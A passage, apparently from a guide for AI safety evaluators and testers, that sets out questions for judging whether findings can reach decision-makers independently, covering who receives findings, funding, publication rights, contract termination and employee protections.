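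These questions help establish which routes are open:

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a finding? | The person who decides on the release, and someone outside the product team | Only the manager whose launch it would delay |
| Who must answer it? | A named person who repairs the fault or signs for accepting the risk | "The team will look into it" |
| By when? | Before the release, or within a set number of days if the system is in use | No date |
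| What may she publish? | Methods, conclusions and limits, with a right to dispute redactions | Whatever the company approves |
| Who pays? | A pooled fund, a government or donors, or else a fee that doesn't depend on the result | A company that also buys other services from the evaluator |
| Who can end the contract? | Either side, with notice and reasons, and she may still publish what she has found | The company, at any time, and it keeps the findings |

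Even a company that can't veto a report could cancel the project a week before the evaluators finish it. The contract should therefore let the evaluators publish what they have established so far, and say that the company ended the work, subject to the same redactions as a finished report.

An employee should ask slightly different questions. She can't expect to publish freely, but she can ask whether she may take a finding to the board, a regulator or an embedded evaluator without her manager's permission. She should ask who sets her bonus and whether it depends on launch dates, rather than who pays. Since her manager can fire her, she could also ask whether someone outside the product team has to approve firing a person who has recently reported a serious fault. Few employers will have this rule, but one that takes the idea seriously is probably a better place to work than one that is offended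 by it.

Contract raters can rarely negotiate these terms, and the secrecy clauses discussed earlier may stop them from even naming the client. The AI company could give them an address for reporting urgent findings directly, so that a warning about a lethal dose doesn't have to pass through two vendors first. A hospital that asks a radiologist to oversee software can use the table almost unchanged, replacing "the release" with "use of the system".

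Good reporting arrangements can have drawbacks. An evaluator who reports to the board may lose daily contact with the engineers who have to fix the faults. If every minor finding needs a signed answer, nobody will have time for the major ones. An employer could reserve the formal route for findings that would justify a delay and handle the rest in ordinary conversation.

Employers can easily make promises in a job interview, so a candidate should also ask about the most recent finding that delayed a release or changed a product, and ask to speak to whoever reported it. A new team may not have an example yet. If a team has tested products for three years and can't name one, either its products have been remarkably safe or it has never persuaded the people who launch them to delay or change one.
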